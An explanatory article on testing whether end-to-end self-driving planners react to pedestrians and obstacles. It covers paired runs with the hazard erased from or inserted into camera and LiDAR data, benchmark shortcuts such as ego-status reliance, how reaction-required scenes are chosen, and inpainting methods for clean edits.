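# Testing whether driving policies respond to hazards by editing their sensor input

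## What the test asks, and why driving scores cannot answer it

An end-to-end driving planner is a machine-learning model that uses a car's sensor data to plan the car's path over the next few seconds. Older self-driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path between them. An end-to-end planner does all of this in one model, which usually learns by imitating recorded human drivers. No programmer gives it a rule to brake for a pedestrian in the lane, so if it does brake, that is because pedestrians and braking went together in the recordings. Testing is needed to find out whether it learned the right connection.

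In one such test, a tester edits the sensor data from a recorded scene, for example by erasing a pedestrian in the car's way from the camera images, then runs the planner on both versions and compares the two paths. The tester can also paste a pedestrian into an empty road. Identical paths mean that the edit did not affect the plan. Different paths are harder to interpret, because a planner's output can change for reasons unrelated to avoiding the pedestrian.

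### What a planner receives and returns

The planner drives a car that researchers call the ego vehicle. The planner in *S2Planner* (2026) is a fairly typical recent design. It takes images from three front-facing cameras, a driving command such as "left" or "straight", and the ego status, which consists of the vehicle's speed, acceleration and recent positions. Other planners add more cameras, earlier frames, or LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The planner outputs a plan, which is a series of future positions, often two per second. The plan reaches between 2.5 and 6 seconds ahead, and a separate controller can then turn it into steering and braking. Many papers call such a planner a driving policy.

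In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) describe two newer families of driving policy that start from large pretrained models. A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a model trained on images and text, which developers then fine-tune to produce a path. Some VLAs write out a chain of reasoning before they plan. A world-action model (WAM) begins as a video generator, which developers fine-tune to produce actions along with future video frames, though some designs predict the frames only during training and skip them on the road. Developers hope that the broad prior knowledge in both families will help in situations that driving recordings hardly contain, such as a person stepping out at close range. But Theodoridis and colleagues point out that the benchmarks on which these models do well consist mostly of uneventful driving, so the rankings leave that hope largely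 untested.

### How researchers score a plan

Three collections of recordings supply most of the scenes. nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026). NAVSIM, a benchmark built on the older nuPlan dataset, has about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples. PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles, or PhysicalAI-AV, is a set of multi-camera clips from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which used it to train its Alpamayo planners.

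The simplest way to score a planner on such recordings is an open-loop test. The planner receives one recorded moment and returns a plan, and the scorer measures how far the plan lies from the path the human driver took. This is usually reported as the L2 error, the average straight-line distance in metres between the planned and driven positions. The plan doesn't affect the next image, which has already been recorded. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car carries out the plan, the simulator produces new sensor images from wherever the car ends up, and the planner plans again. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, does this on 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA.

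A planner can have a lower error on recorded driving and still crash more often in simulation. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) tested several versions of a planner at Waymo. On 10,000 recorded examples, the plainest version had a smaller L2 error than the final one. In simulation, the plainest version hit a parked car in about half of 20 trials, and the final version did so in a tenth of them.

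NAVSIM sits in between. The planner plans once, for four seconds, and a simulated car follows that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The score then looks at the outcome instead of the resemblance to a human:

PDMS = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the drivable area) × (weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort)

Because the first two terms multiply the rest, good progress cannot make up for a crash. A second version of the benchmark adds rule-following terms to the score, now called EPDMS, along with synthetic follow-up views and traffic that responds to the car. This version still falls short of measuring whether a planner copes with what is in front of it, although it appears to come much closer.

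### Good scores for the wrong reasons

The best-known shortcut is to rely on ego status, the vehicle's own motion. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network without cameras, using only ego status and the driving command. Its average L2 error on nuScenes was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a full end-to-end planner with six cameras. When they gave VAD blank images, its object detection fell to zero, but its L2 error rose only to 0.46 m. When they left the images alone and halved the speed that VAD received, the error rose to 3.19 m. This is mostly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where holding the present speed is nearly always close to what the human did. The images were of some use, since VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% without them, but the L2 error alone would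 hardly have revealed that they were missing.

NAVSIM's designers tried to remove this shortcut by excluding scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and heading. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that a constant-speed agent scores 22% on the remaining scenes and the human driver 95%. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found another shortcut. They replaced the current camera view of DrivoR, a leading camera planner, with stored impressions from earlier drives past the same spot. These memories can hold the road layout and how busy the place tends to be, but not the pedestrian who is crossing now. DrivoR scored 93.7 with cameras, 91.1 with memories and 72.9 with neither.

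Löwens and colleagues found that the planner, with no images of traffic, avoided it by driving more cautiously, especially where traffic tends to be dense. Over four seconds, a slower car meets fewer others. Where the planner stopped correctly at a red light or a crosswalk, the ego status had usually shown the car braking already, and the memory supplied the place to stop. These results don't prove that DrivoR ignores traffic when it has cameras, but they do show that NAVSIM would barely penalise it for doing so. The same substitution lowered scores much more on Bench2Drive and on RealEngine, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, so the weakness is more specific to NAVSIM than common to benchmarks in general.

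Caution of this kind can also come from the planner itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the distance six released planners planned to drive with the distance the human drove in the same scene. DiffusionDrive planned half the human's distance. A car that plans to travel 5 m will not hit a pedestrian 8 m away, even if the pedestrian had no effect on the plan, and the paper describes DiffusionDrive as "safe because it stays short". SimLingo planned more than twice the human's distance and collided most often. A plain collision count therefore ranks planners largely by how far they plan to drive.

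The most general version of the problem is causal confusion, in which a model that learns by imitation relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard. Suppose the camera image includes an indicator lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. A network can match the recordings very well by braking whenever the lamp is on. On the road it will never start to brake, because the lamp comes on only after braking has begun. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

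This is hard to catch because the lamp and the braking also occur together in ordinary held-out data. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which one driving network received its own past positions and another did not. The first matched unseen recordings better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but needed more than twice as many interventions when it drove. A year earlier, *ChauffeurNet* had described the same problem with stop signs, where a network might learn to stop only when its past motion already showed it slowing down. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the special case in which the previous action replaces a reason to act, and calls it the "copycat problem".

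Causal confusion persists in modern planners, at least in single frames. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted road users one at a time from the internal scene description of SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, and measured how far the plan moved. On average, deleting road users who could physically affect the ego vehicle moved the plan 9.5 times as much as deleting those who could not. But in individual frames, deleting the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as deleting a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard nuScenes measures by less than 0.1 m.

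### What happens to the scores when the pedestrian disappears

Yang and colleagues erased the pedestrian from nuScenes frames and recomputed the L2 error of all six planners. They also ranked the planners by EPDMS on NAVSIM's Singapore test scenes, first on all 783 and then on the 246 with a pedestrian near the ego vehicle's path. Three of the planners (DiffusionDrive, LTF and DiffusionDriveV2) work from a bird's-eye view of the scene, and the other three are VLAs.

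| Planner | Planned distance relative to the human | L2 error, pedestrian visible | L2 error, pedestrian erased | Rank, all scenes | Rank, near a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.98 m | 0.99 m | 4 | 2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.88 m | 0.91 m | 5 | 3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 1.35 m | 1.31 m | 3 | 6 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 3.28 m | 3.35 m | 6 | 4 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.68 m | 0.66 m | 1 | 5 |
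| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.77 m | 0.72 m | 2 | 1 |

Removing the pedestrian changed the L2 error by at most 0.07 m, and the error fell slightly for three of the six planners. The plans may not have moved, or they may have moved and ended up about as far from the human's path as before. The L2 error would be about the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing each planner's plans with and without the pedestrian.

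The rankings also change near pedestrians, where AutoVLA drops from first to fifth and DiffusionDriveV2 from third to last. Yang and colleagues also tested how well published rankings predict which planners keep at least 1.5 seconds away from a pedestrian in Singapore. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43 for the nuScenes L2 error and 0.09 for the NAVSIM leaderboard. With only six planners, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% significance test. So the figures rule out a dependable match between rank and behaviour near pedestrians, but a moderate relation might still exist.

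Editing may not be necessary if the only goal is to rank planners by risk. A count of collisions with pedestrians on unedited nuScenes frames correlated with the Singapore behaviour at 0.81. But the count does not show why a planner ranks where it does, and a planner that ranks well because its plans are short may drop as soon as further training makes them longer.

### The paired test in its simplest form

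Write π for the planner. The tester prepares two inputs that differ only in the hazard and obtains two plans:

sighted plan S = π(input with the hazard visible)

blind plan B = π(input with the hazard absent)

It does not matter which of the two inputs is the original recording. In a removal test the blind plan comes from the edited images, and in an insertion test the sighted plan does. Either change is a hazard edit. The plan displacement is the average distance between the two plans at matching times:

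D(S, B) = (1/n) Σ ‖S(t) − B(t)‖, summed over the n times t at which both plans give a position

The pairing is strong because both runs have the same road, weather, command and ego status. A planner that simply continues at its present speed, or always produces short plans, returns the same plan in both runs and gets no credit.

Holding the ego status fixed can make removal tests less sensitive. If the human driver had already begun to brake for the pedestrian, the speed and acceleration still reflect that braking after the pedestrian is removed from the images. The blind plan may then slow down too, making the two plans look more alike than they would have a second earlier.

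The harder problem is interpreting a difference between plans, because D measures its size but not its direction. Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 8 m/s with a pedestrian standing 15 m ahead. The blind plan holds that speed and covers 20 m in 2.5 seconds, hitting the pedestrian. One sighted plan brakes steadily and ends at 12 m, while another speeds up just as steadily and ends at 28 m. Each is 8 m from the blind plan at the end and about 2.7 m from it on average, so D is the same for both. Yet the first plan ends 3 m short of the pedestrian, and the second hits the pedestrian sooner than the blind plan does. Telling them apart requires measuring clearance, the gap between the ego vehicle and the hazard along the way. The problem also arises in practice, as Yang and colleagues found that plans which moved went towards the pedestrian about as often as away.

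A plan can also change because the planner reacts to irrelevant changes in the image. Erasing a person alters thousands of pixels and may leave a smudge, and some planners shift their plans after almost any edit. To find out how much of D comes from this sensitivity, a tester needs control edits, such as darker lighting, that should not change the correct plan.

An unchanged plan does not always count against the planner, either. If the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light, or the pedestrian is on the far pavement, the planner should keep its plan despite the edit. The informative scenes are the reaction-required cases, in which the blind plan would hit the hazard or pass too close to it.

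A difference between the plans therefore shows only that the planner is sensitive to the edit. For the difference to count as avoidance, the hazard must cause it, it must be larger than the planner's response to control edits, and it must make the plan safer.

### Earlier forms of the test

The with-and-without comparison began with inputs that were easier to edit than camera images. *ChauffeurNet*'s input was a drawing of the scene from above, with other vehicles as boxes, so objects could be left out without image editing. In 2018 Bansal and colleagues ran their final model on 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs and on 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them. The scenarios were few and simple, but the comparison used the same logic as the paired test.

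Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used real video to identify which road user had made a human driver stop. Their model classified each clip as "Stop" or "Go". They masked one road user at a time, filled the gap as if nobody had been there, and picked the one whose removal raised the "Go" score most. They also noticed that removing a real reason to stop does not always change the right action, which complicates any removal test. For example, a driver who stops behind another car at a red light would stop without that car too.

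*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large benchmark for the opposite question, whether a model's output stays the same when it should. Five people looked at each scene in a set of Waymo recordings and marked every road user who might influence the driver. On average, only 13% qualified. Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the others and ran models that forecast the car's path. The forecast error changed by an average of 25 to 38% of its original size. They ignored the sign of each change when averaging so that increases and decreases would not cancel out, since the error fell in 43% of examples for one of the models. These models worked from lists of tracked objects and a map, so the result does not apply directly to planners that use camera images.

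In 2023, *OCTET*, by Zemni, Chen and colleagues, used an image generator to search for the smallest change to the objects in a street scene that would flip a network's decision, rather than choosing an edit first and observing the output. For one network that judged whether the car could go left, the search moved parked cars on the left closer. This is a good way to discover what a decision depends on, but the networks gave yes-or-no answers, so there was no clearance to measure.

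Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested a planner that outputs a path, in closed loop in CARLA, by setting its inputs to zero one at a time. It drove much worse without the camera and LiDAR features, but removing the separate list of obstacles made no significant difference, perhaps because the obstacles were still present in the sensor features. Zeroing a whole input cannot settle whether the planner was responding to the obstacles there. Erasing one pedestrian from the images, and from the LiDAR data where the planner uses them, comes much closer to settling it.

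## Choosing scenes in which a reaction is required and possible

The paired test needs cases in which the car must react, and recordings contain very few of them. Most recorded pedestrians walk along the pavement, wait at the kerb, or cross in front of a car that has already stopped. A planner that ignored all pedestrians would handle these cases correctly.

Even filtering for moving cars with an object ahead finds few scenes that require a reaction. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, searched PhysicalAI-AV for moments when the car was doing at least 4 m/s and a stationary object stood 8 to 45 m ahead in the strip of road it was about to cover. They found 273 such moments, but most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none of the scenes required braking. Plans from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 touched the object in only 2.5% of samples. Under a stricter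 filter, nuScenes had only a handful of frames in which a moving car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path, because human drivers usually react earlier.

Usable conflicts with vehicles that emerge from behind an obstruction are also rare in recorded driving. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) replayed 33,648 Waymo recordings and found three such conflicts that met its conditions. A tester therefore has to create most of the dangerous scenes by adding a hazard or changing the car's speed. The tester then has to check that, in each scene, the car would come too close to the hazard if it didn't react, and that it still has time to avoid this.

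### When carrying on would be dangerous

Yang and colleagues answer the first question by comparing the blind plan with the pedestrian's logged future, meaning the positions that the recording shows for that person over the next 2.5 seconds:

clearance(t) = ‖B(t) − P(t)‖ − 1.0 m − 0.4 m

Here B(t) is the car's position in the blind plan and P(t) is the pedestrian's position. The subtracted terms are half the car's width and the radius of a standing adult. The case requires a reaction if the clearance drops below 1 m at any time. For example, a blind plan that passes 2 m from the pedestrian's centre leaves 0.6 m of clearance, so a reaction is required. Because P(t) changes over time, the criterion includes cases where the pedestrian is about to step into the road and excludes cases where the pedestrian will be gone before the car arrives.

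Scene selection has to use the blind plan, made with the hazard removed from the sensor input, because the sighted plan may already contain the reaction. Filtering on sighted plans would remove the scenes where the planner reacted successfully, leaving only its failures.

Testing six planners on 246 Singapore scenes from NAVSIM, all with a pedestrian near the car's path, gives 1,476 cases. Under the criterion, only 53 of them require a reaction at the recorded speed. The recorded car was not moving in most of the 246 scenes.

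The criterion has two limitations. First, it treats the car as a disc 2 m across, but the nuScenes car is 4.08 m long, so its front bumper is at least 2 m ahead of the point that the plan tracks. A blind plan that stops with that point 2.4 m short of the pedestrian counts as clear, although the bumper would be touching them. Second, it gives each planner its own set of cases. A planner that plans short paths seldom reaches anybody, so it is tested on fewer cases. This is fair to the individual planner, but two planners' results come partly from different scenes.

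Another drawback of the filter is that it removes scenes in which the hazard makes a good plan worse. Cercola and colleagues applied the same idea in closed loop, in 38 reconstructed scenes where they made the vehicle ahead stop. In 24 scenes, the car had to brake to avoid it. In the other 14, the car's undisturbed drive either passed clear of the stopping place or ended before reaching it. The planner hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes that required braking and in 3 of the 14 that the filter rejects. It seems worth keeping the rejected scenes and reporting them separately.

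Some researchers choose scenes without a blind plan. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) specifies, before any editing, where each type of hazard may be, how it constrains the car's path and which responses are acceptable. This also covers hazards that have no logged future, such as a blocked patch of road. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes whichever object is identified in the model's written reasoning as relevant to its action. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing reasons with actions, but it would miss any hazard missing from that reasoning.

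### How hard the car would have to brake

Two numbers describe how urgent a scene is without reference to any planner. For a car at speed v and a pedestrian at distance d, Yang and colleagues use:

required deceleration = v² / (2 · max(d − 2, 0.5))

time to collision = (d − 2) / v

The required deceleration is the constant braking that would stop the car just short of the pedestrian. The 2 m subtracted from the distance is about half the car's length, and the 0.5 m minimum on the remaining distance keeps the result finite when the pedestrian is almost at the bumper. At 8 m/s with a pedestrian 12 m away, the car has 10 m to stop in, so it must brake at 64/20 = 3.2 m/s². Without braking, it would reach the pedestrian in 10/8 = 1.25 s.

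| Speed | Distance | Required deceleration | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 12 m | 0.8 m/s² | 2.5 s |
| 4 m/s | 5 m | 2.7 m/s² | 0.75 s |
| 8 m/s | 12 m | 3.2 m/s² | 1.25 s |
| 8 m/s | 8 m | 5.3 m/s² | 0.75 s |
| 8 m/s | 5 m | 10.7 m/s² | 0.38 s |

For comparison, the rule-based reference car in *OnCue* uses 3 m/s² as comfortable braking, and Theodoridis and colleagues take 8 m/s² as the most that a passenger car can manage on a dry road. The case at 12 m and 8 m/s is thus a firm but ordinary stop, while the last row requires harder braking than the car can manage. Yang and colleagues' criterion sets no upper limit on the braking required. Their nuScenes pedestrians stand 5 to 12 m away, so a car travelling at 8 m/s could not stop before reaching the nearest of them.

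Time to collision alone does not determine how hard a car must brake. Two rows of the table share a value of 0.75 s, but the faster car has to brake twice as hard because, above the floor, the required deceleration is v divided by twice the time to collision. Both quantities are calculated for a pedestrian who stays put. Someone who is crossing may have left the lane by the time the car gets there, in which case gentler braking is enough.

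Neither formula allows for any delay. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) assume that braking begins after half a second and that the car should stop 1 m short. The car at 8 m/s would then travel 4 m before braking and have only 5 m of the 10 m left to stop in, which doubles the required deceleration to 6.4 m/s². Software also adds delay. In Cercola and colleagues' set-up, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.3 seconds to produce each new plan, but an open-loop test counts this time as zero.

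### Putting the hazard on the path the car drove

Theodoridis and colleagues insert hazards into recorded drives instead of searching for dangerous scenes. They find where the front bumper was on the human's recorded path after a look-ahead time of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds, and put a standing pedestrian or a stationary car there. A crossing pedestrian instead walks at 1.4 m/s and reaches that spot when the bumper does. Driving as recorded would have caused a collision.

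The benchmark excludes samples in which the car was moving at less than 5 km/h and those in which any of the three objects would not fit. For an object to fit, its spot had to be empty in the LiDAR data, the ground there had to be measurable, and at least one camera had to show the object. This left 3,228 of the 12,146 samples in NAVSIM's test split and 1,045 of 5,500 clips from PhysicalAI-AV. The cars in them travel at 5 to 40 km/h, so the benchmark doesn't cover fast roads.

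An object on the human's path is on the planner's path only if the planner drives much as the human did. This is usually true. For the four planners that learned from NAVSIM data, less than 1% of blind plans avoided the object's position at any look-ahead time. But on the NAVSIM scenes, 43% of Alpamayo 2's blind plans missed the standing pedestrian at 2.0 seconds. Alpamayo 2 had fewer cameras and a slower frame rate there than in training, and its plans often left the road or hit something else. On PhysicalAI-AV, which matches its training, the figure was 2.4%. Theodoridis and colleagues keep these cases and score the blind plan against the object as a baseline, so a planner gets no credit for missing the object by chance. Also checking the blind plan when choosing scenes, as Yang and colleagues do, would remove these cases.

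A simulation identifies the cases that no planner could pass by braking. In it, a car follows the human driver's path from its measured speed and brakes at a constant rate. If no rate up to 8 m/s² prevents the collision, the case is unavoidable. At a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, 22% of the NAVSIM cases and 28% of the PhysicalAI-AV cases are unavoidable. None are at the longer look-aheads.

The pattern follows from the formula above. At a steady speed v, an object τ seconds ahead requires a deceleration of v/(2τ). With τ = 0.5 s, the deceleration in m/s² equals the speed in m/s, so any car faster than 8 m/s (29 km/h) cannot brake hard enough to stop in time. With τ = 1.0 s, even the fastest car in the pool, at 40 km/h, needs only 5.6 m/s². If the reaction were delayed by half a second, no car could stop for an object 0.5 seconds ahead, and cars above 29 km/h would also fail at 1.0 second.

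Leaving out the unavoidable cases changed the measured benefit of seeing the object by at most 0.2 percentage points, because the planners avoided almost nothing at 0.5 seconds. The exclusion would matter more for a more capable planner. Cercola and colleagues saw this when they used the exact position of each obstacle to steer Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA. At the sites where they tested the full range of distances, every remaining overlap came from obstacles 8 m away, where a car or truck left no room to stop.

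### Replaying a scene at another speed

Yang and colleagues obtained most of their reaction-required cases by changing the speed given to each planner to 4 or 8 m/s while leaving the images unchanged. With this change, a car waiting in front of a pedestrian becomes one that is about to hit them. The original speed and the two altered speeds give 4,428 cases, of which 787 require a reaction, and all but 53 of those 787 come from the altered speeds. The share of cases that require a reaction ranges from 11% to 30% across planners.

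Changing the speed reported to a planner takes very little work, since it needs no new scenes and no further image editing. But the camera frames that some planners receive can contradict the false speed. AutoVLA receives four frames from each camera that span 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 8 m/s covers 12 m. Alpamayo 1.5 receives four frames spanning 0.3 seconds, during which the same car covers 2.4 m. If the recorded car was standing still, the frames don't show it moving forward. Yang and colleagues nevertheless replayed all six planners with a changed speed.

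Theodoridis and colleagues also alter the speed, but only for three planners that see a single frame. They picked 308 NAVSIM scenes in which a nearly stationary vehicle stood 5 to 15 m ahead of a slow or waiting car. For each of four look-ahead times, they set the car's speed so that it would reach the vehicle in that time, and changed its past positions to match. The images are entirely real, which is a considerable advantage over inserted objects. But the shortest look-ahead time, 0.5 seconds, requires extreme speeds of 36 to 99 km/h. Even the slowest car would have to brake at 10 m/s² to stop within 5 m, so braking cannot prevent a collision in any of the 0.5-second cases. Averages over all four look-ahead times include these cases.

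It is hard to say how much the contradiction between a false speed and the images matters for planners that use several frames. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave vision-language models a false value for the car's speed and found that they largely followed it without checking it against the images. Giving them five frames instead of one did not help, with one exception. Cercola and colleagues found that removing the record of past motion changed Alpamayo 1.5's planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. A planner that relies so heavily on past motion probably accepts the false speed even when the images contradict it.

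A planner that infers its speed from video, however, may plan as if it were standing still when given the same frame repeatedly. When Cercola and colleagues did this with VaVAM, its plans became too short to reach the obstacle. The blind-plan criterion partly guards against this because it excludes cases in which the plan wouldn't reach the pedestrian.

The planner then accepts the speed but receives a combination of inputs that was absent from its training data. If it fails to brake, that is weaker evidence than the same failure with consistent input. Yang and colleagues found genuine avoidance to be just as rare at recorded speed, in one of 53 cases, but 53 cases are too few to be conclusive. Another problem affects single-frame planners. The pedestrian's logged future comes from an encounter with the real car, and a person who walked out in front of a waiting car might well have stayed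 on the kerb if it had been approaching at 8 m/s.

### When a hidden hazard comes into view

A pedestrian suddenly appearing on open road half a second's travel ahead of the car is odd, because an attentive driver would have seen them long before. Occlusion can naturally explain a late appearance, and studies of occlusion treat the moment when the pedestrian first becomes visible as a variable to control.

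Luo and colleagues place a parked vehicle at the kerb and have a pedestrian walk out from behind it. In the first frame in which a camera shows the pedestrian, they set the time to collision to between 1.10 and 2.00 seconds. The car has slowed to 4 m/s by then, so with their half-second delay and 1 m margin, the required deceleration is 5.7 m/s² at 1.10 seconds and 1.6 m/s² at 2.00 seconds. They reject any scene that would require more than 8 m/s².

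Collisions in these scenes are avoidable only because the car slowed down before it reached the parked vehicle. If a pedestrian appears 5 m ahead, a car travelling at 4 m/s would reach them in 1.25 seconds. At 8 m/s, the car would travel 4 m during the delay, and the margin would take up the remaining 1 m, leaving no distance for braking.

*OnCue* labels scenes according to this distinction. A simulated reference car drives the recorded route without responding to the hidden road user, and Ma and colleagues search a library of 1,316 braking, accelerating and steering manoeuvres for one that avoids the collision. If a safe manoeuvre exists from the moment the road user becomes visible, the scene is Reactive. If one exists only when the search may start earlier, as though the obstruction were transparent, the scene is Anticipatory. Of 484 Reactive scenes, 85% still had a safe manoeuvre after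 a delay of 0.3 seconds and 78% after 0.5 seconds.

The search is more informative than checking whether a collision disappears once the planner can see through the obstruction. Ma and colleagues found 56 collisions that disappeared in this way with PDM-Closed, a planner that works from object positions instead of images. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre still existed after the road user came into view, so the late view did not make these collisions unavoidable.

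The labels depend on how the car approaches. When the reference car drove 20% slower, about half of the Anticipatory scenes with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive. Only the Reactive scenes are directly useful for a paired test on camera images. Until the pedestrian emerges, the images with and without them are identical, so the sighted and blind plans are the same however cautiously the planner approaches the parked vehicle.

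## Removing a hazard from the sensor data

When a recording contains a hazard, the tester needs a second version of the input without it, which the planner uses to make the blind plan. Ideally, this version matches what the sensors would have recorded if the hazard had never been there. The tester locates the object in the image, outlines it, widens the outline slightly and fills the outlined area with plausible background (inpainting). If the planner uses LiDAR, the tester must also delete the object's points. The tester repeats these edits for every camera and earlier frame that shows the object, then checks the result.

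Three recent projects remove objects from sensor data for different purposes. Yang and colleagues remove one pedestrian per scene to see whether planners avoid people. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues remove the object named in a VLA's written reasoning as the reason for its action. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) test which objects influence NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 at all. They took one frame from each of 210 nuScenes scenes and removed every detected object, one at a time, which gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

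| | Yang and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues | Panda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they locate the object | 3D box from the dataset | detector that takes a text description | detector with a fixed list of classes |
| What fills the gap | LaMa, an inpainting network | ObjectClear, an object remover | Gemini's image editor |
| Images edited | front camera | every camera and frame showing the object | one front-camera image |
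| Check of the finished edit | independent detector | inspection, with rejection of bad edits | none described |

### Why a black box or a blur will not do

A planner can't be expected to respond to a black rectangle over the pedestrian as it would to empty road, though the rectangle would be much easier to add. The planner's training images contained no black rectangles standing in the lane, so its response to one is unpredictable, and the tester can't separate that response from the effect of removing the pedestrian.

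Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this problem in image classifiers by blacking out small squares of ordinary photographs and tracking how the labels changed. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, increasingly predicted a few unrelated labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. Filling the squares with the average colour or with random colours gave much the same result. In a test closer to the driving case, they blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs, and this often changed which other objects the network recognised.

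Blacked-out regions disrupt newer networks less, but can still cause errors. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process each as a separate unit, called a token. Alpamayo 1 also works on tokens, 180 per camera image. In the same experiments, a vision transformer coped much better with black squares than ResNet-50 did. But Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then classifies the scan as "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of it, with the tumour still visible. The errors were consistently skewed towards "healthy".

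A consistent bias of this sort would be especially harmful in a paired test. If a black patch makes the planner slow down, the blind plan gets shorter, and the sighted plan then appears to move towards the pedestrian. If the patch makes the planner speed up instead, the sighted plan looks like braking for the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian had no effect.

Blurring is flawed in a different way, because it leaves part of the object in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a photograph showed after blurring all of it. A blurred pedestrian is still a person-sized blob in the road. If a planner brakes for the blob, its plans for the original and blurred inputs will be similar, and it will appear not to react to the pedestrian.

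There are two other ways around the problem, but neither suits this test well. Retraining the model on images with missing parts helped ResNet-50 a great deal, but a retrained planner is no longer the planner under test. Deleting the tokens that cover the pedestrian is the other option, and for vision transformers this worked better than blacking out the area. But it requires access to the planner's internals and leaves the planner with no information about that part of the road, whereas the blind plan should show what the planner does when its input shows a clear road. Inpainting supplies a picture of clear road, which is why Panda and colleagues chose it over colour fills and blur, though Sridhar and colleagues point out that it can add artefacts of its own.

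### Finding and outlining the object

nuScenes comes with hand-made labels, including a 3D box around each pedestrian and a 2D box in the image. Yang and colleagues project the 3D box into the image, because the 2D boxes are not reliably matched to the right person when people are close to the car and partly hidden. A wrong match would erase a bystander and leave the hazard where it was.

Manalu and colleagues extract a phrase for the key object from the planner's reasoning and give it to an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever a text describes. Panda and colleagues use YOLOv8, a detector for common object classes, and pick the frame with the most detected objects in each scene. Either method can miss an object, which then never gets tested, or detect a false one, which gets tested as if it were real. The edited image may show no sign of either error. In one of the 210 scenes,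 the most influential "object" was a tennis racket, which may well have been a misdetection.

The box then goes to a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. Yang and colleagues use SAM, the Segment Anything Model, and give it both the box and a prompt on the pedestrian's torso. They crop the resulting mask to the box, then widen it by 9 pixels.

Widening the mask matters because pixels at the edge of a person mix the person's colour with the background. If the mask is too tight, it leaves a person-shaped rim, and the inpainting may spread the rim's colours into the gap. If it is too wide, it also covers kerbs, lane markings or a neighbouring pedestrian. *SceneCrafter* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues), which describes a scene editor developed at Waymo, reports that masks often overran the objects and that this did the most harm with small ones. The editor uses the object's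 3D box instead of a mask to specify the edit.

### Filling the gap

A good fill shows the road that the pedestrian was hiding. General-purpose inpainting models tend to put a new object there instead, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention*. The problem is worse in street scenes. Zhu and colleagues note that almost all driving footage shows streets with traffic, so a model trained on it learns little about what an empty street looks like. They therefore trained their model only on the background pixels of each image. In crowded scenes, similar people or cars next to the gap can also cause errors in the fill, a problem that *DORS* (2026) aims to reduce. If a new pedestrian or car appears in the gap, the planner has an obstacle in both runs, so comparing the runs can fail to reveal a real response.

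The fill also has to reproduce the road surface accurately. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (2025) used inpainting to erase the recording car's bonnet from road images, and judged the fills on road texture, continuity of the lane markings and absence of visible artefacts. These criteria are sensible for hazard removal too, because a fill that bends a lane line could shift the blind plan sideways and make the sighted plan look like a swerve around the pedestrian.

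Manalu and colleagues compared three removers before choosing one. Five people each rated 100 clips on a scale of 1 to 5. They first judged the edited image on its own, then compared it with the original.

| Question | ObjectClear | RORem | DiffuEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited image look real? | 4.45 | 3.40 | 3.19 |
| Is the object gone and the background well filled? | 4.64 | 3.65 | 3.24 |
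| Are its shadows, reflections and glare gone? | 4.67 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
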